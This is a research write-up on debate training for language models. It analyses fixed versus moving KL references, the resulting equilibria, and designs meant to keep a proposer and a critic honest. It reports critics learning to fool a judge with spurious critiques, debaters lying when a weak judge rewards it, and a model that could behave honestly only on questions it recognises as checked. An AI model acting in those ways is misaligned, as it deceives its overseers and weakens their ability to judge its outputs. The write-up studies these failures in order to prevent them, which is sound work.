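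A fixed reference policy changes the payoffs at every step, so it is part of the dynamics. If the reference moves, the starting reference ρ0 is part of the initialization and can influence the outcome only where the votes allow more than one equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues' critic had no such choice of equilibria, since attacking earned more than conceding, and two different prompts led to the same behavior.

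### Other evidence about answers and critiques

Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a similar setup on easier mathematics problems. As in their own experiment, the proposer's accuracy rose while the critiques got worse, with the critic learning to win with spurious ones. The judge's verdicts became less reliable in the concurrent work, whereas the reliability of Kenton and colleagues' judge held steady. They attribute part of this difference to the easier problems, which the starting model could already mostly solve, but the two projects also used different models and different limits on what the players could write.

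The proposer's answers can improve even as the judge gets worse, because the proposer learns from differences in reward between its own solutions. If the critic persuades the judge to reject 60 percent of correct solutions and 90 percent of incorrect ones, a correct solution still receives an average reward of 0.4, compared with 0.1 for an incorrect one, so the proposer still benefits from being right. That incentive disappears if the critic's attacks succeed equally often against correct and incorrect solutions.

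Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, studied the game in 2026 without changing any model's weights. It used best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n solutions and keeps the one that does best with the judge. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a weaker model judge every pair. They could then calculate the outcome if the proposer chose the best of any number of solutions and the critic chose the most damaging of any number of critiques.

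On programming problems, optimizing the proposer against the judge alone raised its win rate but lowered its accuracy, and adding a critic reversed that loss. Surprisingly, optimizing the critic made no measurable difference. The researchers call this inconclusive, because the experiment used only 28 questions and their method can't detect small gains. Selecting stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming problems, because those critiques contained a working counterexample. On another problem, where even the best of ten critiques had none, stronger optimization of the critic reduced accuracy. These results fit Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps only when it can judge answers better than the judge can.

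In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, critics that did not learn alongside the proposer gave results no better than having no critic. The difference may arise because a proposer trained by reinforcement learning has time to discover what a fixed critic overlooks, while best-of-n applies too little optimization pressure. Neither experiment used an honest reference as its fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment's prompt forbade its critic to concede that a solution was right, so that critic was adversarial from the start.

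Best-of-n has no KL penalty, but it stays close to the model that supplies the samples. Choosing the best of ten samples makes an answer at most ten times as likely, and the KL divergence from the original model is at most about 1.4. A moving reference has no such limit. At α = 0.2, an answer with a constant advantage of 0.1 gains a factor of ten in its odds in about five stages, and the factor keeps growing after that. Best-of-n results are therefore more informative about a single stage near ρ0 than about the final equilibrium.

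An earlier experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained debaters on reading questions with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO). Standard DPO learns from pairs of better and worse replies and measures the model's changes against a fixed reference. The researchers assigned the debaters answers to argue for, and half the time the answer was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that better debaters can help a judge, but not which answer a debater would choose.

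Guan and Hou's is therefore the only one of the 2026 experiments with a documented KL penalty toward the starting model, and its prover hardly learned. No published debate experiment has trained two capable debaters to a stable result with a fixed reference and then repeated the run with a moving one.

### Which of the three cases applies

The earlier calculations distinguished games where lying is always advantageous, games with both honest and dishonest equilibria, and games where every equilibrium is honest. Answers and critiques seem to fall into different cases.

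For answers, the evidence from mathematics favors the case in which every equilibrium is honest, at least on most problems and with a trained critic. The proposer reached a similar peak accuracy whether its instructions asked for right or wrong answers. If the votes had favored neither right nor wrong answers, the two starting points should have led to different results. The accuracy also lasted, whereas a lasting reward for wrong answers should have lowered it, as happened without a critic. On this evidence, a moving reference would do little harm to the answers and could help by removing false ones that a fixed reference keeps.

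There are good reasons not to extend this conclusion very far. Accuracy is an average, so a minority of problems on which lying is rewarded could go unnoticed, as in the game with digits. About a quarter of the trained proposer's answers were still wrong. Most of these may be honest mistakes, but the experiments don't separate them from answers that the model had reason to think were false. An instruction to answer wrongly is also a mild test, because the model could still solve the problems and only had to stop following a prompt. Finally, mathematics has definite answers, and a critic may find it much harder to expose a persuasive false answer on questions of judgment or taste.

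The evidence on critiques points to the case in which dishonesty is always the better strategy. Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference, and critics conceded less often after more training. The word limits made attacks less effective but did not make honesty the better strategy. A moving reference would remove an honest critic here, as it did in the table of judge's votes.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie. They plan to keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate when the model is in use. They compare the critic to a defense attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win, so a critic that conceded too readily could let false answers through.

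This defense works if dishonesty stays within the critic's role. But in their experiment one set of weights plays both roles, so every update that teaches the critic to attack correct solutions also changes the model that writes the answers. The proposer's accuracy in mathematics did not drop. The experiment didn't test whether the model became less truthful elsewhere, for instance when a user asks it to review someone's work, which is much closer to what it was trained to do as a critic.

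## Ways to keep exact convergence and an honest reference

Replacing the reference lets training reach an exact Nash equilibrium but removes the pull toward the honest starting model ρ0. Annealing keeps that pull and ends at the equilibrium nearest to ρ0, but training slows as the penalty weakens, and noisy payoffs can make it unstable. Other designs try to reach an exact equilibrium and keep the pull toward ρ0 without weakening the penalty. For each, we need to know whether training reaches an exact Nash equilibrium, whether anything still pulls the policy toward ρ0, and whether anyone has proved this.

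### Mixing the initial model back in

One design replaces the reference after every stage but puts a little of the initial model back. If π_k is the solution of stage k, the next reference is

ρ_{k+1}(a) ∝ ρ0(a)^β × π_k(a)^{1−β},

where β is a weight between 0 and 1. Nash-MD uses the same kind of geometric mixture.

With a constant β, some bias remains. When the stages stop changing the policy, it satisfies

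π(a) ∝ ρ0(a)^β × π(a)^{1−β} × exp(q(a)/α).

Dividing by π(a)^{1−β} and taking the root of order β gives

π(a) ∝ ρ0(a) × exp( q(a)/(αβ) ).

This is the condition for training against ρ0 alone with strength αβ. So mixing back with α = 0.2 and β = 0.05 ends at the same policy as training against a fixed ρ0 with strength 0.01. In matching pennies, with a starting reference of 99.9 percent heads, this leaves an exploitability of 0.07. The pull toward ρ0 never disappears, but it is too weak to preserve honesty in the game where lying always earns an extra 0.1. A model that starts 99 percent honest in that game ends 0.45 percent honest.

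This is faster than setting α to 0.01 because each stage still has a penalty of 0.2, so training can take much larger steps within it. Tiapkin and colleagues' method for language models is the same design in a different form, with a penalty of strength αβ toward ρ0 and another of strength α(1−β) toward the latest policy.

Reaching an exact equilibrium requires β to shrink. Suppose ρ0 has weight 1/k in the reference for stage k, so the first stage uses ρ0 alone and the second uses an equal mixture. The following table shows the result in the careless-critic game, again with α = 0.2. In that game, the plain moving reference made the proposer permanently 32.5 percent dishonest.

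| Stage | Proposer dishonest | Critic careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2% | 22.1% |
| 2 | 26.5% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 22.7% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 14% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 10.7% | under 0.01% |
| Limit | 10% | 0% |

The proposer returns to its initial rate of lying, as it does under annealing. To see why, we can write out the policy after K stages:

π_K(a) ∝ ρ0(a) × exp( [ (1/K) q_1(a) + (2/K) q_2(a) + … + (K/K) q_K(a) ] / α ).

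With a plain moving reference, every stage keeps its full weight forever. Here the first stage has only a hundredth of its original weight after 100 stages, so the proposer gradually loses what it gained from the critic's early mistakes. After K stages the weights add up to (K+1)/2, which grows without limit, so the probability of an action that stays worse than the others still goes to zero.

The weight on ρ0 must not shrink too fast. If it were 1/k² instead of 1/k, half of the first stage's contribution would remain permanently, and the proposer would end up about 23 percent dishonest. The usual condition is that the weights go to zero but their sum is infinite, which holds for 1/k but not for 1/k².

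Shrinking weights help less against noise. In the earlier example of random drift, a proposer that started 10 percent dishonest was between 0.6 and 69 percent dishonest (one standard deviation either way) after 100 stages with a plain moving reference. With weights of 1/k, the range is 1.9 to 39 percent, and it keeps widening as training continues. A constant β of 0.05 holds it at about 4 to 22 percent. So a developer who shrinks β also has to make later stages more accurate, for example by making them longer.

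### What the convergence theorems cover

Mathematicians have studied this kind of mixing since long before anyone used it in games. A Halpern iteration repeats the step

x_{n+1} = β_n u + (1−β_n) T(x_n),

where u is a fixed anchor and T is a map that never moves two points farther apart. By a theorem of Wittmann, which *Quantitative results for Halpern iterations of nonexpansive mappings* (2013) analyzes, the iteration converges to the fixed point of T closest to the starting point, and weights of 1/(n+1) are allowed. *Tikhonov regularization of monotone operator flows not only ensures strong convergence* (2024) also treats weights that shrink more slowly than this.

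Here, T takes a reference and returns the solution of the stage. If the penalty is squared distance, T meets Wittmann's condition, and its fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria. The result is a Halpern-type proximal-point algorithm, which *Quantitative results on a Halpern-type proximal point algorithm* (2020) traces to Kamimura and Takahashi and, independently, to Xu. The anchor determines which fixed point the algorithm converges to. Without an anchor, the proximal-point iteration reaches only "some uncertain fixed point", a phrase *HPPP* (2024) uses for a related method.

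Tikhonov methods put the vanishing pull inside each stage instead of mixing afterward. *Abstract strongly convergent variants of the proximal point algorithm* (2021) derives their convergence directly from the results for Halpern iterations. The version in *Inducing strong convergence into the asymptotic behaviour of proximal splitting algorithms* (2016) converges to the solution nearest the origin. When the solutions are probability distributions, this solution is the one closest to uniform, so a developer would have to center the pull on ρ0 instead.

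*Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) also mixes the initial policy into the reference, with the aim of speeding up convergence. The k-th reference is an ordinary average of probabilities in which the initial policy has weight 1/(k+1), and the penalty is a squared distance. The paper proves that this method converges to an exact equilibrium. When payoffs are exact, its bound on exploitability falls roughly as 1/T, where T is the total number of updates, compared with 1/√T for APMD, the group's earlier method with a plain moving reference. With noisy payoffs, the bound falls roughly as 1/T^(1/7), compared with 1/T^(1/10) for APMD, so halving it takes 128 times as many updates instead of about a thousand.

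These bounds do not identify which equilibrium training reaches. The Halpern theorems suggest it is the one nearest to the initial policy in squared distance, at least if the stages are accurate enough. In the noisy case, the stages must be so long that a million updates cover only about seven, ignoring constants, so the initial policy would still have a weight of one eighth in the last reference.

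Squared distance is a poor measure of honesty for a language model. If training raises the probability of a certain lie from one in a billion to 1 percent, and takes that probability from a single true answer, half the squared distance is 0.0001, whereas the KL divergence is about 0.15. The squared-distance penalty for this change would be tiny, so the equilibrium nearest to ρ0 by that measure could give noticeable probability to many lies that had almost none under ρ0.

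*Halpern-Mann's iterations for Bregman strongly nonexpansive mappings in reflexive Banach spaces* (Zhu and Chang, 2013) proves a result close to the theorem needed to keep an honest reference. It replaces squared distance with a Bregman divergence and mixes the gradients of the underlying convex function instead of the points themselves. For KL divergence, this means taking a geometric mixture of probabilities. The iteration also averages each new point with the old one. If the weights on the anchor go to zero but their sum is infinite, the iteration converges to the fixed point nearest to the anchor.

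But their theorem requires a convex function that is finite and smooth everywhere. The function behind KL divergence is defined only for non-negative numbers, and its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an equilibrium that leaves an action unused, since that action has probability zero. The careless-critic game has only such equilibria, because the critic is never careless at equilibrium.

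*A Bregman projection method for approximating fixed points of quasi-Bregman nonexpansive mappings* (Bauschke, Chen and Wang, 2013) gives another way to find the fixed point nearest to the start. A stage never increases the divergence from any equilibrium, so a policy that is farther from the stage's solution than from its reference can't be an equilibrium. The method rules out all such policies after each step and moves to the remaining policy nearest to the start. It also needs a function that is finite everywhere, and it has to store what every earlier stage ruled out, which would be impractical for a large network.

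For games where each player moves once, a short argument fills part of the gap. Suppose the stages are solved exactly, ρ0 has full support and weight 1/k, and the policies converge to some limit. The total weight on payoffs grows without bound, so the probability of any action that is worse than another at the limit goes to zero, and the limit is a Nash equilibrium. If one of the opponent's moves is strictly worse than its other moves at the limit, the probability of that move falls exponentially. Its total influence on the player's policy therefore goes to zero, as the influence of the critic's early carelessness did in the table. The limit then satisfies the mathematical condition for the equilibrium nearest to ρ0 in KL divergence.

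This argument assumes that the policies converge. A full proof would have to establish that, and also handle inexact stages and games with several moves. No one has directly tested shrinking weights on a language model with a known honest reference.

### Forbidding dishonest actions

A developer could instead remove dishonest actions from the game. Moving the reference can't bring back an action that ρ0 excludes, so this protection doesn't weaken over time. Training then converges to an exact equilibrium, but of the smaller game that remains.

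That equilibrium can be far from any equilibrium of the full game. In the careless-critic game, suppose the developer prevents the proposer from lying. Careful and careless critics then earn the same, so a critic that starts careless half the time stays that way. In the full game, a proposer could win half the time against this critic by lying. If the developer's rule misses one kind of lie, training has not prepared the critic to catch it.

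The rule is also hard to write. A list of allowed words can't exclude false answers, because false numbers are written with the same digits as true ones. A filter that recognized every false answer would make debate unnecessary. It is more realistic to use rules that a program can check, such as requiring every quotation to appear in the source text. These rules remove some lies permanently, but the players can still lie in other ways.

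Another possibility is to allow only actions that are likely under the honest model, but evidence from Diplomacy, a board game of alliances between seven players, suggests that this is not enough. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a search algorithm chose among at most 30 actions per player, all of them likely under a model of human play. Without a penalty, the search still predicted human moves much less accurately than the model did, because it chose these plausible actions with different frequencies.

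### Anchoring only the proposer

In deployment, people see the proposer's answer and not the critic's attack, so a developer could keep ρ0 as the proposer's reference and replace only the critic's.

Matching pennies shows why penalizing one player differs from penalizing both. Suppose Alice's reference is 99.9 percent heads, α is 0.2 and Bob has no penalty. If Alice plays heads slightly more than half the time, Bob can exploit this, and she loses 2 points per unit of added probability while her penalty falls by only about 1.4. She therefore stays at exactly 50 percent heads, even though her penalty never goes away. When both players were penalized with α at 0.2, Alice showed heads 90 percent of the time.

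But Bob's policy is distorted. He shows heads only about 15 percent of the time to counteract Alice's pull toward heads, so Alice could win 0.69 per round by always showing tails. The pair is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, but Alice's policy is still an equilibrium policy, which is enough if only her policy will be used.

In *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization*, Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result. They penalize one player by the squared size of its strategy vector, which pulls it toward even play. If the penalty is below a certain strength, which depends on the game, that player's strategy is exactly an equilibrium strategy of the original game. As in matching pennies, this is because the player loses an amount at least proportional to its distance from the equilibrium strategies, and a weak enough penalty can't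 offset that loss.

The players also converge exponentially fast, although one of them has no penalty. In a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, a penalty of 1.5 on one player led that player to the exact equilibrium strategy, while the same penalty on both players led far from it. In that game, penalizing one player gave the exact strategy at any strength below 2.5. Abe and colleagues also give a version of the algorithm that doesn't require knowing this limit.

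The proof would work equally well for squared distance from ρ0. With KL divergence, the result is exact for a small enough α if the proposer's equilibrium policies nearest to ρ0 use every action. Otherwise, the proposer keeps a small probability on every action those policies don't use. In the original table of judge's votes, a proposer that starts with 10 percent false answers ends with 0.9 percent at α = 0.2 and about 0.0005 percent at α = 0.05.

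If the proposer ends at an equilibrium policy, it must be the one nearest to ρ0, because all of its equilibrium policies guarantee the same payoff and only the penalty distinguishes them. In the careless-critic game, the proposer ends exactly 10 percent dishonest for any α, with a critic that is always careful. At α = 0.2, the proposer is down to 10.1 percent after ten stages, compared with 17.4 percent when mixing back with weights of 1/k.

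Convergence is also easier to prove than for mixing. Let F(c) be the highest penalized payoff that any proposer can get against a critic with policy c. F is convex, and each stage finds the policy that minimizes F plus the penalty for leaving the critic's latest reference. This is the proximal-point method for ordinary minimization, with no second player. After K stages, F is within α KL(c*||c_0)/K of its minimum, where c_0 is the initial critic and c* is a critic that achieves the minimum. This bound holds with KL divergence and unused actions, as long as each player moves once and each stage is solved exactly.

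In practice, one set of weights usually produces both the answers and the critiques. A developer can still use different references by comparing answers with ρ0 and critiques with a recent copy of the model, which requires storing both. This would keep the answers near ρ0 but leave the critic free to become dishonest. The developer would still need word limits or better judging to restrain the critic, and the penalty on answers might not stop the critic's habits from affecting other uses of the model.

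Another difficulty is that nobody knows the threshold for a real debate. If the judge only slightly prefers the equilibrium answer, α must be very small for the proposer's policy to be exact.

### Keeping the reference fixed

If the developer doesn't need exact convergence, they can keep ρ0 and choose α well. The best evidence for this comes from game programs designed both to win and to play like people. Human-like play is similar to honesty here in that the reference has it and the reward doesn't measure it.

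Jacob and colleagues started with networks trained to imitate human players in chess and Go. They added tree search, which looks ahead from the current position and can improve on the network's first choice. Earlier work had shown that this kind of search acts approximately like a KL penalty for departing from the network's policy, with a setting that controls the penalty's strength.

With a well-chosen setting, search made the programs both stronger and more human-like. Accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 53.2 to 54.3 percent for chess players rated 1900 to 1999, and from 57.8 to 58.5 percent for professional Go players. The programs with search also won over 85 percent of their games against the networks alone. When the pull was too weak, accuracy fell below that of the original networks, to 52.4 percent in chess and 57.1 percent in Go.

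Jacob and colleagues developed piKL-Hedge for a version of Diplomacy without messages between players. The algorithm explicitly adds a penalty, α KL(π||ρ), to each player's objective. At α = 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as high against six copies of that network. At α = 0.001, a milder pull toward human play, it scored about 5 percent higher than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6 percent better. Diplomacy rewards cooperation, which gives a player reason to act as others expect, but debate does not obviously share this feature.

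They also tested two agents that learned by self-play without a pull toward human play. One started from scratch and predicted 29.1 percent of human moves. The other started from a policy trained on human games but predicted only 37.8 percent. Starting from a human-like policy did not keep the agent human-like, much as the "Honest Broker" prompt did not keep Kenton and colleagues' critic honest.

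The guarantees are weaker than the results. In two-player zero-sum games, piKL-Hedge's average policy approaches an equilibrium only up to an error proportional to α. The paper also proves that the long-run divergence from the reference is at most D/α, where D is the largest possible reward. With D = 1 and α = 0.1, the bound is 10, which is easily enough divergence for an honest model to become dishonest.

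Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the idea from search to training in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their agents, called Diplodocus, learned by self-play with a penalty for moving away from a policy trained on human games. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two of these agents had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating. The penalty therefore did not stop long training from producing a very strong player.

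*The Consensus Game* (2023), by Jacob, Shen and colleagues, applied a fixed reference to truthfulness more directly. In this game, a generator is told to give either a correct or an incorrect answer and picks one from a list. A discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both win if the guess is right. They could succeed with any private code, including one in which false answers mean "correct", so the game has many useless equilibria. Penalizing the players for moving away from the language model's initial policies favors an equilibrium in which "correct" keeps its usual meaning.

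The method changes how a model ranks its answers without changing its weights. With it, LLaMA-7B outperformed the much larger LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B on several benchmarks. The players want the same outcome, so the theorems for zero-sum games don't apply. But the result supports the idea that a fixed reference can select a truthful equilibrium when the rewards don't favor any one equilibrium.

Later methods such as Nash-MD and Nash Prox brought fixed references into preference training for language models, where researchers mostly measured win rates. The game results show that a fixed reference can preserve a property that doesn't affect the reward, but they are less informative about a property that lowers it. Human-like moves are usually good moves, so the reference and the reward mostly favor the same behavior, but they conflict directly when a lie fools the judge.

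The following table compares the designs.

| Design | Exact equilibrium? | Pull toward ρ0? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing back, constant β | No | Yes, with strength αβ | Follows from the equilibrium condition |
| Mixing back, shrinking β | Yes | Yes, but it fades | Proof for squared distance, partial argument for KL |
| Forbidding dishonest actions | Only in the smaller game | Not needed for forbidden actions | Follows from the update formula |
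| Anchoring only the proposer | For the proposer, if α is small enough; KL may leave a small remainder | For the proposer only | Proof for games with one move each |
| Fixed reference | No | Yes | Proof, and experiments in games |

### When no equilibrium is honest

None of these designs can both converge exactly and keep the debater honest if every equilibrium is dishonest. In the game where lying always earns an extra 0.1, a debater that is honest 90 percent of the time could gain 0.09 by lying every time, so its play can't be part of a Nash equilibrium, whatever reference its developers choose.

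Each design therefore fails to meet one of the two goals in this game. Shrinking the weight on ρ0 leads to an exact equilibrium, but no honesty remains. Forbidding both players to lie keeps them honest, but their exploitability is 0.2 in the full game. Anchoring one debater at α = 0.2 with KL divergence keeps it 98.4 percent honest, but its policy is not an equilibrium policy. With a squared-distance penalty weak enough to give an exact result, that debater would always lie.

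The developer has to change the payoffs instead, through the judge or the rules. In an earlier example, the judge's mistakes gave a true answer 0.5 on average and a false one 0.7. Suppose the developer secretly includes some questions with known answers, and on those gives the proposer 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. If these questions make up a fraction f of the total, the truth earns more when

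0.5 × (1−f) + f > 0.7 × (1−f),

which requires f to be greater than one sixth. With more than one checked question in six, a proposer that follows a single policy for all questions does better by telling the truth.

This works only if the proposer can't tell the checked questions from the rest. Questions with known answers are often easier, and a model that recognized them could be honest there and lie elsewhere. The checks also do nothing for the critic unless developers score its critiques too. For questions nobody can check, developers still need a judge or a set of rules under which the truthful answer wins.
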